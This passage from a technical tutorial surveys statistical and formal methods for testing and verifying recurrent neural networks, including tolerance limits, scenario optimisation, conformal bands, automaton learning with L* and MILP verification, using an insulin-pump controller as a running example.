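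The violation disproves the claim that no permitted run breaks the rule, but it doesn't determine p. If the errors are independent, p is below 10⁻⁶² and patients will almost certainly never experience the failure. If one sensor in a thousand reads 3 too high all day, p is at least 0.1%. The same violation is consistent with both cases, so the engineers have to find out how real sensors fail. Webb and colleagues add that the closest violation can matter more than p when an adversary chooses the inputs.

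Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely violation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use reinforcement learning to choose the random events in a simulation. The learner receives a reward if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty that increases with the run's distance from failure. At each step it also receives the logarithm of that step's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so maximizing the total reward favors more likely failures.

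One version of the method controls only the simulator's random seeds, so it never has to read or set the system's internal state. This makes it suitable for recurrent networks. Lee and colleagues also describe a variant that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one. The pump's engineers could use this variant to check whether a retrained network has faults that the old one did not.

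Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system using a search that chose unfavourable pilot behaviour. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had failed to find one. The 18% is the success rate of the search, not the risk to a flight. When a later version of the system was tested on almost six million random encounters from the same statistical model, only about 0.017% ended in a near collision.

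## Bounding the range of outputs instead of the failure rate

A violation probability is the chance of breaking a limit that the engineers set before testing, such as a maximum dose of 2 units. If they have no limit in mind, they can run the network many times, record the largest dose it sets, and calculate how rarely the dose on a new day will exceed it.

### Tolerance limits

The engineers simulate 59 independent days and record the highest dose of each. The largest of these 59 doses is a tolerance limit, meaning they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of new days will stay at or below it. The limit is too low only if it falls below the dose that exactly 5% of days exceed. That requires all 59 days to come from the other 95%, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The zero-failure bound uses the same calculation, so with 46,050 days the engineers can be 99% confident that at most one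 new day in 10,000 will exceed the largest sampled dose.

A range with a lower and an upper limit, for example for a day's total insulin, requires a sample of 93 days instead of 59, because new days can fall outside it at either end. The statistician Wilks published the theory in 1942. According to *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes*, it applies to any continuous population, so the engineers don't need to know how the doses are distributed.

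The limits tend to be loose. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the 59-run rule, which is common in nuclear safety analysis, tends to overstate the 95th percentile substantially. For a normal distribution, the 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 59 values typically lies about 2.27 above it. Engineers who can do 93 runs may use the second-largest value instead, which has the same guarantee and typically lies 2.10 standard deviations above the mean.

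The limit also changes from one sample to the next. Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call it a remarkable weakness that a repeated search can produce a higher limit with non-negligible probability. If a second team simulates another 59 days, it has an even chance of finding a higher maximum dose than the first team did. A regulator who approved the lower figure may then think one of the teams made a mistake, even though neither did.

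### The scenario approach

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extend this idea to regions described by d adjustable numbers. An interval has two, its ends, and a disk has three, its radius and the two coordinates of its centre. The engineers draw N runs and choose the smallest region that contains them all. The problem must be convex, meaning that if two settings of the numbers satisfy a run's constraint, every setting between them does too.

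Let V be the probability that a new run falls outside the chosen region. Then

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

The formula works because at most d of the runs determine the region. For an interval, these are the runs with the lowest and highest values, and removing any other run does not change the interval. The remaining runs therefore test the region, and all of them fall inside it, but the formula has to allow for any d of the N runs having been the ones that determined it. If exactly d runs always determine the region, the two sides of the formula are equal.

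With d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, which again gives 59 runs. With d = 2 and ε = 5%, it is 0.95^N + N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1), which first drops below 5% at N = 93. The same sum appears in the Clopper–Pearson limit for d − 1 violations, so each further adjustable number requires as many extra runs as allowing one more violation.

| Adjustable numbers | Example for the pump | Runs for ε = 5%, 95% confidence | Runs for ε = 10⁻⁴, 99% confidence |
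|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper limit on the day's highest dose | 59 | 46,050 |
| 2 | Lower and upper limit on the day's total insulin | 93 | 66,400 |
| 3 | Strip around a line that relates total insulin to mean glucose | 124 | 84,100 |
| 4 | Lower and upper limits on both total insulin and mean glucose | 153 | 100,500 |

Campi and Garatti illustrate the three-number case with 1,650 random points and the narrowest strip that contains them. The strip covers at least 99% of the distribution with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. For the same strip, an earlier bound gave a confidence of at least −47.4, which is uninformative because confidence can't be negative.

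The engineers have to choose the shape before they see the runs. If they try an interval, a strip and a disk and report whichever looks tightest, the formula does not account for that extra freedom. They also have to decide in advance whether to drop outliers, since one unusual day can determine the whole range. With one upper limit, dropping the r largest values weakens the guarantee as much as adding r adjustable numbers. For regions with more than one adjustable number, Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, point out that the existing bound is not tight. They analyse a scheme that removes runs in stages and computes a new region at each stage.

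### An LSTM with a stability condition

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, applied the scenario approach to a recurrent network and combined it with a proof that the network's state (its memory) stays bounded as long as its inputs do. They proved input-to-state stability, which requires the size of the state at step k to be at most the sum of three terms. The first depends on the initial state and shrinks to zero as k grows, the second depends on the largest input, and the third depends on a bias vector.

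Their proof follows the total size of the LSTM's two vectors over one step. Let |c| be the sum of the absolute values in the cell state and |h| the same for the hidden vector. Let f, i and o be upper limits on the forget, input and output gates, and let |U| measure the weights that feed h back into the cell. The new cell state is at most f|c| + i|U||h| plus a contribution from the input and the bias. The new hidden vector is at most o times the new cell state. Adding the two gives

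new total ≤ (1 + o)f|c| + (1 + o)i|U||h| + K

where K depends only on the weights, the largest input and the bias. The network is stable if (1 + o)f and (1 + o)i|U| are both below 1. If both are at most 1 − a, the total after k steps is at most (1 − a)^k times its initial value, plus K/a. Engineers can check the two conditions on a trained network, or impose them during training as Bonassi and colleagues did.

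The first condition severely restricts memory. Bonassi and colleagues compute o from the weights with a formula that never gives less than 0.5, so f must be below 2/3. Each step therefore removes at least a third of every value in the cell state, and after 12 steps, an hour on the pump, less than 1% is left. The network can retain information for longer only by feeding it back through h. This may be acceptable when the network imitates a process that settles quickly, but the network loses the long memory that gates are meant to provide.

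*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes a sufficient condition of this type, so that more networks qualify. It also proves incremental stability, under which two copies of a network that start in different hidden states and receive the same inputs end up in the same state. This property is more useful for the pump, because the effect of an old sensor error then fades. Input-to-state stability alone does not make the effect of the initial state vanish, although Bonassi and colleagues write that their condition does. For example, the one-number network h_t = tanh(2x_t h_(t−1)) is input-to-state stable, but if it receives the input 1 forever, it settles near 0.96 from any positive initial state and near −0.96 from any negative one.

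The outputs are a linear function of h, so a bound on the state also bounds the outputs. But an LSTM's outputs are bounded even without stability, because every component of its hidden vector lies between −1 and 1. Such bounds are usually too wide to show that a network is safe. Bonassi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound from their proof may be excessively conservative, so they estimate the range by sampling.

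Their test case is a chemical process in which an alkaline flow neutralises an acid stream. They trained an LSTM with five cells to predict the pH from the alkaline flow, using 4,400 samples from a simulator, and it reached a fit of 98% on separate data. They then ran it on random input sequences of 2,000 steps (about five and a half hours) from random initial states, and recorded the largest output of each run. Their formula for the number of runs is (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), where d counts the adjustable numbers and 1 − δ is the confidence. With d = 1, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives 2,964 runs. The formula is a simpler, looser version of the binomial sum, which requires only 1,375. By the binomial sum, 2,964 runs support an ε of 0.47% at the same confidence.

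They repeated this for ten limits on the size of the input and did the same with the simulated plant. The network's outputs stayed in almost the same region as the plant's, within a radius of about 1 on a normalised scale. This limit on the outputs applies to all 2,000 steps of a new run at once. However, a network could have the same range as the plant and still predict badly, for example by predicting a high pH whenever the real one was low.

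### Mapping the safe part of the input space

A single range for all inputs can hide that a network is safe in most situations and unsafe in a few. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use tolerance limits to find where a network is safe. Their method, ε-ProVe, first rewrites the property so that a negative output means a violation, then draws n random points from a box of inputs. If all the outputs are zero or positive, it lists the box as safe, and if all are negative, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests both halves the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

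The tests used n = 3,500 and aimed for a total confidence of 99.9% that each box listed as safe is at least 99.5% safe. On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the input space. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. On one network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the input space, while plain sampling estimated that 99.25% of the space was safe.

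Up to 0.5% of the inputs in a "safe" box may still be unsafe. The total confidence calculation also counts only the boxes that the method returns, not all the boxes it tests. With the 3,500 samples, however, a box that is more than 0.5% unsafe passes with a probability below 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the 99.9% confidence still holds for up to about 41,600 tested boxes.

ε-ProVe treats feedforward networks. Engineers could unroll the pump's network and apply the method to whole days, but cutting the range of each of the 288 readings in half just once would produce about 5 × 10⁸⁶ boxes. The method also draws its points uniformly from each box, so its percentages are shares of the input space rather than of the days that patients experience.

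### Tubes around the hidden state

Tolerance limits and the scenario approach always leave out a fraction ε of the runs. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, aim to enclose all of them and accept doubt only about whether the enclosure is correct. Their method handles continuous-time recurrent networks, in which the hidden state follows a differential equation instead of changing in steps. The uncertainty lies only in the initial state, which can be anywhere in a small ball. For each time point, GoTube does the following:

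1. It draws initial states from the surface of the ball and computes where each one, and the ball's centre, ends up.
2. It finds the largest distance m between a sampled end point and the centre's end point, and multiplies it by a safety factor, usually 1.1.
3. For each sampled state, it computes a local Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly a small change in the initial state changes the end point. From this it works out how large a patch around the sample must end up within 1.1m.
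4. It draws more samples until the patches cover enough of the surface for the stated confidence.

For example, suppose m = 1, so the limit is 1.1, and a sample ends at a distance of 0.6 with a Lipschitz constant of 2. If that constant changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the patch's radius r solves 0.6 + 2r + 5r² = 1.1, so r is about 0.17. A sample that ends close to the limit gets a much smaller patch.

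The balls for successive time points form a tube. In one test, a continuous-time recurrent network balanced a pole on a cart. Over one second, GoTube's tube had a volume of 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ for the best deterministic tool. Volumes exaggerate differences, because halving the radius of a ball in 16 dimensions divides its volume by 65,536. The difference was clearer over ten seconds, when GoTube still produced a usable tube and all the deterministic tools failed. Those tools enclose the states at one time point and compute the next enclosure from the whole of the previous one, including its slack, so the slack accumulates. GoTube follows individual trajectories and adds its safety factor only once at each time point. It also handled a network over two seconds with 16 state variables, the same number as the pump's network.

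The main weakness is step 3, where GoTube uses the samples to estimate how fast the Lipschitz constant can change. If the network reacts very sharply in a narrow region that no sample reached, the patches will be too large. The proven confidence also applies to only one time point, so to be 99% confident about a tube with 100 time points, the engineers would need 99.99% at each. According to Gruenbacher and colleagues, the number of samples needed can grow sharply for small safety margins and high dimensions, and the method is not yet suitable for systems with random disturbances. This excludes the pump, because patients eat at random times and its sensor is noisy.

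A further obstacle for ordinary recurrent networks is that engineers would have to sample the interior of the ball as well as its surface. In continuous time, the surface is enough because trajectories that start at different points never merge, so the outermost end points come from the surface. A network that works in steps can map different hidden states to the same one, and its most distant end point may come from inside the ball.

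*TubeDAgger* (2025) uses such tubes during training. It uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert policy visits, aiming to reduce how often an expert has to intervene while another policy learns.

### Bands around whole trajectories

A limit on the day's highest dose or lowest glucose stays the same all day. With a forecast for each step, engineers can use conformal prediction to get a band that follows the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts a whole day of glucose values from the first few readings. The engineers run it on n calibration days that they did not use to build it, and score each day by its largest forecast error. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. If this score is 20, the band extends 20 above and below the forecast at every step.

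If the new day comes from the same distribution as the calibration days, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it does not exceed the chosen score with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are, but a bad model makes the band wider.

For ε = 5%, conformal prediction needs only 19 calibration days, compared with 59 for a tolerance limit, because its guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. Any particular set of 19 days has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of producing a band that contains fewer than 95% of new days, and a 14% chance of one that contains fewer than 90%. With 59 days and the largest score, the chance of containing fewer than 95% falls to 5%. With 999 days, the ordinary conformal rule usually gives a true coverage within 1.4 percentage points of 95%. The two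 approaches are closely related, and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) combines them to verify tubes that neural networks compute.

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the data would not change its probability. Independent days satisfy this, but the steps within a day do not, because forecasts usually get worse over time. The engineers therefore cannot use this morning's errors to calibrate a band for this afternoon. Scoring each day by its largest error avoids the problem, because the argument then ranks whole days instead of steps. To keep the last few hours from determining the width of the whole band, the engineers can divide each error by the typical error at that step, if they measure the typical errors on other days.

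If each of the 288 steps had its own 95% band instead, a day would often leave the band at some step. If the errors at different steps were independent, almost no day would stay inside throughout. Widening each step's band enough to guarantee 95% coverage for the whole day would require at least 5,759 calibration days.

A band with good average coverage can also be unreliable in a particular situation. If glucose stays low for hours on 4% of days, a 95% band could miss all of these days and still meet its guarantee, as long as it contained 99% of the others. The engineers can calibrate separately for such days, but they would need to recognise them from the readings available at the time of the forecast and simulate about 475 days to get 19 of them. Every further distinction, such as the patient's age or the time of the last meal, divides the calibration data again.

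The guarantee can also fail once decisions depend on the band. If the pump cuts the dose whenever the band reaches low glucose, the following hours no longer resemble the calibration days, when the pump made no such cuts. The engineers would have to calibrate with the cuts in place, but the cuts depend on the width of the band, which the calibration is supposed to determine.

### Choosing between a failure rate and a range

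If a doctor or regulator has already set a limit, counting violations is simpler. When another team repeats the test, the limit stays the same and only the estimated failure rate changes. Pal and Makai recommend replacing tolerance limits with the sign test, which counts how many runs fall on each side of a fixed value.

A range is more informative when engineers want to know how much margin they have. Two controllers may both complete 46,050 days without exceeding 2 units, even if one never goes above 1.2 and the other reaches 1.99. The failure-rate bound is the same for both, but the tolerance limits would show the difference, and the second controller would be worth re-examining before anyone changed the sensor or the patient group.

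The score from multilevel splitting turns the pump's rule about three low readings into a limit on a single number, because the score is positive exactly on days with a violation. If the highest score in 46,050 days is −2, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that at most one day in 10,000 scores above −2. This claim implies the zero-failure bound and adds the margin, so they can report both from the same runs without correcting for two claims.

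Neither statement limits how large the dose can be on the remaining days. On the one day in 10,000 when the dose exceeds a tolerance limit of 1.2 units, it could be 1.3 units or 20. If the harm depends on the size of the dose, the engineers should put a hard cap on the dose in the pump's software, outside the network.

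## Learning an automaton of the network while testing it

When a network reads symbols from a finite alphabet, engineers can use its answers to build a finite automaton that imitates it. A program can check whether a small automaton satisfies a property on strings of every length, and engineers can then test any violating string on the network. Random testing is still necessary because the automaton may differ from the network on untested strings.

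These methods need a network that accepts or rejects each string. The pump's network fits if we treat each of the 361 possible readings as a letter and say that the network accepts a string when it raises the dose at the last reading. The pump's rule then requires the network to reject every string whose last three readings are below 70.

### How L* learns an automaton

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the target accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a hypothesized automaton matches the target and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which the two disagree.

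Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) work through a small example in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The target accepts the strings that repeat "ab" zero or more times.

1. L* asks about the empty string, a and b. The target accepts only the empty string, so the automaton needs an accepting start state and a rejecting state.
2. L* asks about aa and ab, and learns that b after a leads back to an accepting state. The target rejects both a and b, so L* assumes for now that they lead to the same state.
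3. The resulting two-state hypothesis accepts ab but also bb. An equivalence query returns bb as a counterexample.
4. L* now knows that adding b to a gives an accepted string and adding b to b does not. It therefore puts a and b in different states, and the new three-state hypothesis is correct.

L* keeps two strings in the same state until it finds an ending that separates them. If the target is a finite automaton, L* eventually finds the smallest equivalent one.

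No one can answer an equivalence query exactly for a neural network, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Angluin's substitute draws random strings and checks whether the network and the hypothesis agree on all of them. If they do, the zero-failure bound limits the probability that they disagree on a random string. The two-state hypothesis above wrongly accepts about a third of long random strings, so this test would reject it almost immediately, but a hypothesis that is wrong on one string in a million would probably pass.

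Each failed test leads to a new hypothesis and another test. As with retrained networks, the tests use δ/2, δ/4 and so on, so the i-th test requires (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε strings. With ε and δ both at 1%, this means 530 strings for the first test and 1,154 for the tenth.

### Checking the property after every hypothesis

Engineers could extract an automaton first and check the property afterwards. But the automaton may become very large, and a violation in it may be a mistake in the automaton rather than in the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore check the property each time L* produces a hypothesis. Their property-directed method adapts black-box checking, a technique for finite-state systems that *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) evaluates as a way to find bugs. It works as follows:

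1. L* puts membership queries to the network until it has a hypothesis H.
2. A model checker determines whether H accepts any string that the property forbids.
3. If H does, the method tries that string on the network. If the network accepts it too, the method reports a counterexample and stops. Otherwise H was wrong, and L* uses the string to correct it.
4. If H accepts no forbidden string, the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* corrects H. If it finds none, the method reports "satisfied".

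A reported counterexample is certain to be real, because the network has accepted a forbidden string. This holds regardless of how accurate H was or how the method found the string.

A "satisfied" verdict depends on the random test. H accepts no forbidden string, so it rejects every forbidden string that the network accepts. Therefore, if the probability that the network accepts a random string and H rejects it is at most ε, the network's violation probability is also at most ε.

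The engineers would have obtained the same limit on p by checking the same random strings directly against the property, so the automaton does not make this guarantee stronger. The direct test is also easier to pass, because disagreements about permitted strings don't count as failures. The automaton is useful because it can help the engineers decide where to look for violations.

### The experiment on 30 networks

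To create test cases, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random automata with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM to imitate each one with at least 95% accuracy on its training data. They then made specifications by loosening each automaton, turning some of its rejecting states into accepting ones. A network violates a specification if it accepts a string that the loosened automaton rejects. This produced 30 networks and 138 specifications, and they set both ε and δ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

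| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |

Full extraction did badly because it was designed to imitate everything the network does. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

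The shorter counterexamples are a clear advantage over plain sampling, since an engineer can trace 11 letters through a network much more easily than 111. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because the two methods had different stopping rules. Plain sampling used Hoeffding's formula, which requires 16.6 million test strings, while the property-directed method used Angluin's formula, which requires about 16,600 in the first round.

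Plain sampling made about 39.5 million queries over all 138 specifications. That is enough for only two complete samples, so at least 14 of the 16 checks that found no violation must have stopped early. If all 16 reached the ten-minute limit, they took 9,600 of the roughly 12,700 seconds that plain sampling used in total. The other 122 checks then averaged about 25 seconds, close to the property-directed method's 21.

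The unfinished checks are still good evidence. At its average speed, plain sampling tests about 1.9 million strings in ten minutes. If none of them violates the specification, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on p of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 99.95% confidence, more than 100 times lower than the experiment's target.

The property-directed method found no violation for 29 specifications, but plain sampling shows that the network violated at least 13 of these. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows violations with a probability of up to 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the 16 checks did time out, the successful plain-sampling checks needed about 79,000 strings on average, so some violations were probably too rare for a test of 16,600 strings to detect.

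Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested robustness, the property that changing a few letters of a string does not change the network's answer. All the networks passed. On two simple languages, the property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 for two versions of sampling. The stopping rule may explain this difference as well, because with ε and δ at 1%, Hoeffding's formula requires about 26,500 strings, 50 times as many as Angluin's first round.

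### Faults that repeat

The automaton can also turn one counterexample into many. In one case the network wrongly accepted abcee, and in the learned automaton the letters abce led back to the state where they began. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e. The network wrongly accepted all 100 strings, the longest of which had 401 letters.

To automate this, they run the learned automaton and the specification side by side and look for loops that return both to their earlier states. However many times such a loop repeats, the learned automaton still accepts the string and the specification still forbids it, so they only need to check the network's answer. They call the fault a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions are violations. They found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

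This partly makes up for the rarity of long strings in random samples. A pump engineer might find that a particular hour of readings can repeat all day and still end in a forbidden rise, which points to a fault in what the network stores. The 100 repetitions do not prove that the fault continues forever, because the network's hidden state can change slightly with each repetition even though the automaton's state does not.

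### Networks that recognise contact sequences

In another experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise sequences of people in which an infection could have passed from each person to the next. Each letter was a person in a school, hospital, workplace or other setting. The networks had an average accuracy of 99% on test data. The property required only that consecutive people in an accepted sequence had met, regardless of when.

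All three methods found a violation in every network. Plain sampling took 0.48 seconds on average and the property-directed method 0.41, while full extraction took almost 11 minutes. The property-directed method always returned a sequence of two people, using an automaton with only two states. Plain sampling's counterexamples had an average length of about 13, mostly because one had a length of 71, and the median was 3.

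Khmelnitsky and colleagues interpret the short counterexamples as contacts that the networks had learned wrongly. However, the valid sequences in the training data had between 5 and 15 people, so a network may accept a false pair because it was never trained on such a short input. The engineers could test this by putting the same pair into a longer sequence and checking whether the network still accepts it.

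### Where the test strings come from

The journal version of the paper also compares three ways to draw strings for the random test, with a limit of five minutes per check. Strings from the fixed random distribution revealed 94 violations. Strings generated from the current hypothesis revealed 109 and took less than half as long. A search that favoured strings for which the network's output was least certain revealed only 30.

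The "satisfied" verdict, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues state it, is justified only when the strings are drawn from the fixed distribution. When the strings come from the hypothesis, their distribution changes each time L* corrects the hypothesis. The generator also avoids repeating strings, so the draws are not independent. The guided search does not draw from a stated distribution. Engineers can still use either of these two methods to find counterexamples.

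### Learning only the violations

Mayr, Visca and Yovine use L* to learn an automaton of the violations, the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids, rather than an automaton of the network. To answer a membership query, a program checks the string against the network and the property separately and combines the results. The property can therefore be any program that accepts or rejects a string, including a second neural network.

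If the learned automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the property, because L* adds an accepting state only after a query has found a real violation. The automaton then approximately describes the violations, and the queries supply concrete examples. If the automaton accepts no strings, p is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

When the final automaton is empty, the method amounts to plain random sampling. Once L* has seen a violation, every later hypothesis accepts at least one string, so the final automaton can be empty only if the first random test found no violations. With ε and δ at 1%, this test used 600 strings in two of the case studies. The zero-failure bound requires 459, but the method needs more because it reserves part of δ for later rounds.

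Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the theory and apply the method to more cases:

- **Cruise control.** The property allows braking only after the car has accelerated since the last braking. The method found no violation in 0.004 seconds on average. Extracting a full automaton took over a minute, and three of the four automata extracted with ε at 1% violated the property. These were false alarms, as the network rejected every counterexample they produced.
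- **An online shop.** Mayr and colleagues deliberately trained the network on faulty sequences, such as buying from an empty cart. The method detected that the network had learned them.
- **Server logs.** A classifier had labelled no abnormal log as normal on a balanced test set of 33,600 logs. The method found that it accepted some logs containing message types that never occurred in its normal training logs, with the first violation appearing within about six seconds on average.
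- **Two networks.** Both networks passed a check against the same grammar, but a direct comparison showed that they were not equivalent. One of them rejected the empty string.

The fault in the log classifier may come from its fixed threshold. The classifier labels a log as normal if the network gives the whole sequence a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. This probability shrinks with every message, so a very short log can pass even if it contains an unlikely message. The learned automaton supports this explanation, since it shows violations in which the suspicious message is among the first two.

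An empty result can mean little when ε is large. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to recognise correctly nested brackets of two kinds, and it reached 99.65% accuracy. They ran the method five times with ε at 0.5%. One run found a violation after about a minute and a half. The reported times imply that the other four finished within a few hundredths of a second, presumably with an empty result. Those four results would be correct if the network accepts a wrong string less than 0.5% of the time, even though it does make mistakes.

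### When learning does not end

L* always terminates if some finite automaton matches the target exactly, but a recurrent network can accept a set of strings that no finite automaton matches. Suppose the toy network with weights of 1 receives +1 for the letter a and −1 for b, and accepts a string when its hidden state ends at 0. After five a's, the state returns to 0 only after at least five b's. An automaton would need a separate state for every possible count, and the count has no upper limit, so L* could keep adding states forever.

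Random testing often ends the learning process anyway, because random strings rarely reach high counts, so a moderately large automaton can pass the test. For example, Mayr and colleagues extracted an automaton in every run from a network for a single kind of bracket.

For other cases they use Bounded-L*, which stops at a maximum number of states. The last automaton may then have failed its random test, so they calculate an error bound from the number of disagreements. This bound can be far larger than the ε the user asked for. For automata extracted from the network for two kinds of bracket, with ε set to 0.005%, the 2020 paper gave an average error bound of 0.2%. The 2021 paper lists the same running times but gives a bound of 16%, because its theorem covers every automaton the algorithm could have returned, not only the one a particular run returned. Any violation found during learning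 is still certain, however large the error bound.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not terminate either. It can stop early if it finds a violation, but to report "satisfied" it needs an automaton that accepts almost everything the network accepts. If the network obeys the property but behaves in a complicated way on permitted strings, L* may therefore run indefinitely without reaching a verdict. The engineers could run the direct test of the property alongside this method, since that test ends after a fixed number of strings.

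### What "satisfied" means for real inputs

The limit on p holds only for the distribution of the test strings. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on 16,455 human DNA sequences to recognise a TATA-box, a short region rich in the letters T and A that marks where a gene's transcription begins. They then used the method to check whether the network reported a TATA-box in sequences that lacked one. The method found no such error in about 106,000 sequences and gave a limit of 10⁻⁴ on p.

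The test sequences were random strings of 50 letters, while human DNA is far from random, so the limit is weak evidence about errors on real genes. The property also covers only one kind of error. A network that never reported a TATA-box would pass, so the result does not justify the paper's conclusion that the network is a probably correct approximation of the property.

The engineers can draw the pump's test strings from simulated days and count a day as failed if, after any reading, the network raises the dose and the hypothesis does not. Because each sample is a whole day, a "satisfied" verdict gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation in a day.

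Another problem is that the strings L* and the model checker construct need not resemble anything a patient would produce. A counterexample such as 400, 40, 40, 40 shows a fault in the network, but perhaps not one that would endanger a patient. The engineers can change the property to forbid a rise only if consecutive readings also differ by no more than a set amount. A finite automaton can check this condition by remembering the last reading, and the model checker will then construct only strings that meet it.

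### Larger alphabets and nested structures

L* tries every letter from every state. With the pump's 361 readings as letters, a hypothesis with 26 states would take at least 9,386 queries, compared with 130 for an alphabet of five letters. If the sensor returned decimals instead of whole numbers, the alphabet could be too large to list.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggested register automata for such cases. These can store input values and compare later values with them, so they don't need a separate state for each number. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) covers this type. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses a different type that can also handle infinite alphabets, including vectors of decimal numbers. Its algorithm is passive, meaning that it learns from recorded runs and makes no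 queries of its own. The engineers could therefore limit its data to realistic days, but it could not test an unusual string to settle whether two states are different.

Barbot and colleagues learned a context-free grammar from the network, instead of a finite automaton, to handle nested structures such as brackets. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) continues with tree automata. These read trees instead of strings, so they can represent nesting of any depth with a fixed number of states.

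## What formal verification proves that sampling does not, and at what cost

A "satisfied" verdict from the automaton methods depends on a random sample, so it allows a small share of violations. *BaB-prob* (2025) calls this probabilistic verification and contrasts it with deterministic verification, which checks whether a property holds for every input in a given set. To cover infinitely many inputs, a deterministic verifier computes with whole sets, as in the interval calculation for the toy network. It is hard to keep the description of these sets both manageable and accurate over many steps.

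### Unrolling the network into one large problem

Akintunde and colleagues turn the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. In the standard encoding, a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, gets one such variable d. Its output y then has to satisfy four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

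They force y to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. The verifier adds inequalities for the initial states, the environment and a violation of the property. If a solver finds values that satisfy all of them, these values describe a run that violates the property. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds.

Akintunde and colleagues tested this on a network with 16 hidden units that balances a pendulum by pushing it left or right at every step. They asked whether the pendulum could lean more than a given angle left of vertical after n steps. For an angle of 18°, the faster of their two encodings took 0.25 seconds for three steps and 32 seconds for seven, but only 0.7 seconds for eight. The property probably fails at eight steps, because a constant push to the left tips the pendulum by about 19° in that time, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds one violation.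 The longest proof seems to cover seven steps.

Akintunde and colleagues write that their tool scales well with the number of steps, but its running time grew about 130-fold between three and seven steps. In the worst case, the solver has to consider both values of d for every ReLU. The pump's network is the same size as theirs, but over a day it has 4,608 hidden units to encode.

### Replacing the history with an invariant

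Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling by looking for an inductive invariant (a condition that every step preserves). Their example is the toy network with weights of 1. Its inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the property is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proof works as follows:

1. Guess a limit on the stored hidden state that depends on time. Here the guess is that it is at most 3(t − 1) before step t.
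2. Check that every step preserves the limit. Adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t, which is the limit before step t + 1.
3. Treat the stored hidden state as an ordinary input that can take any value within the limit, and check the property. By step five, the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15.

Each check needs only one copy of the network, however long the run is. If a limit fails in step 2, the tool tries a looser one, and if the property fails in step 3, it tries a tighter limit.

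On one small network, Jacoby and colleagues' method proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while Akintunde and colleagues' tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then tested six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, over 2 to 20 steps. For each query, they tried to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 could not raise the runner-up's score above that of the speaker the network had chosen. They succeeded on 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 95 minutes. These proofs do not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could win.

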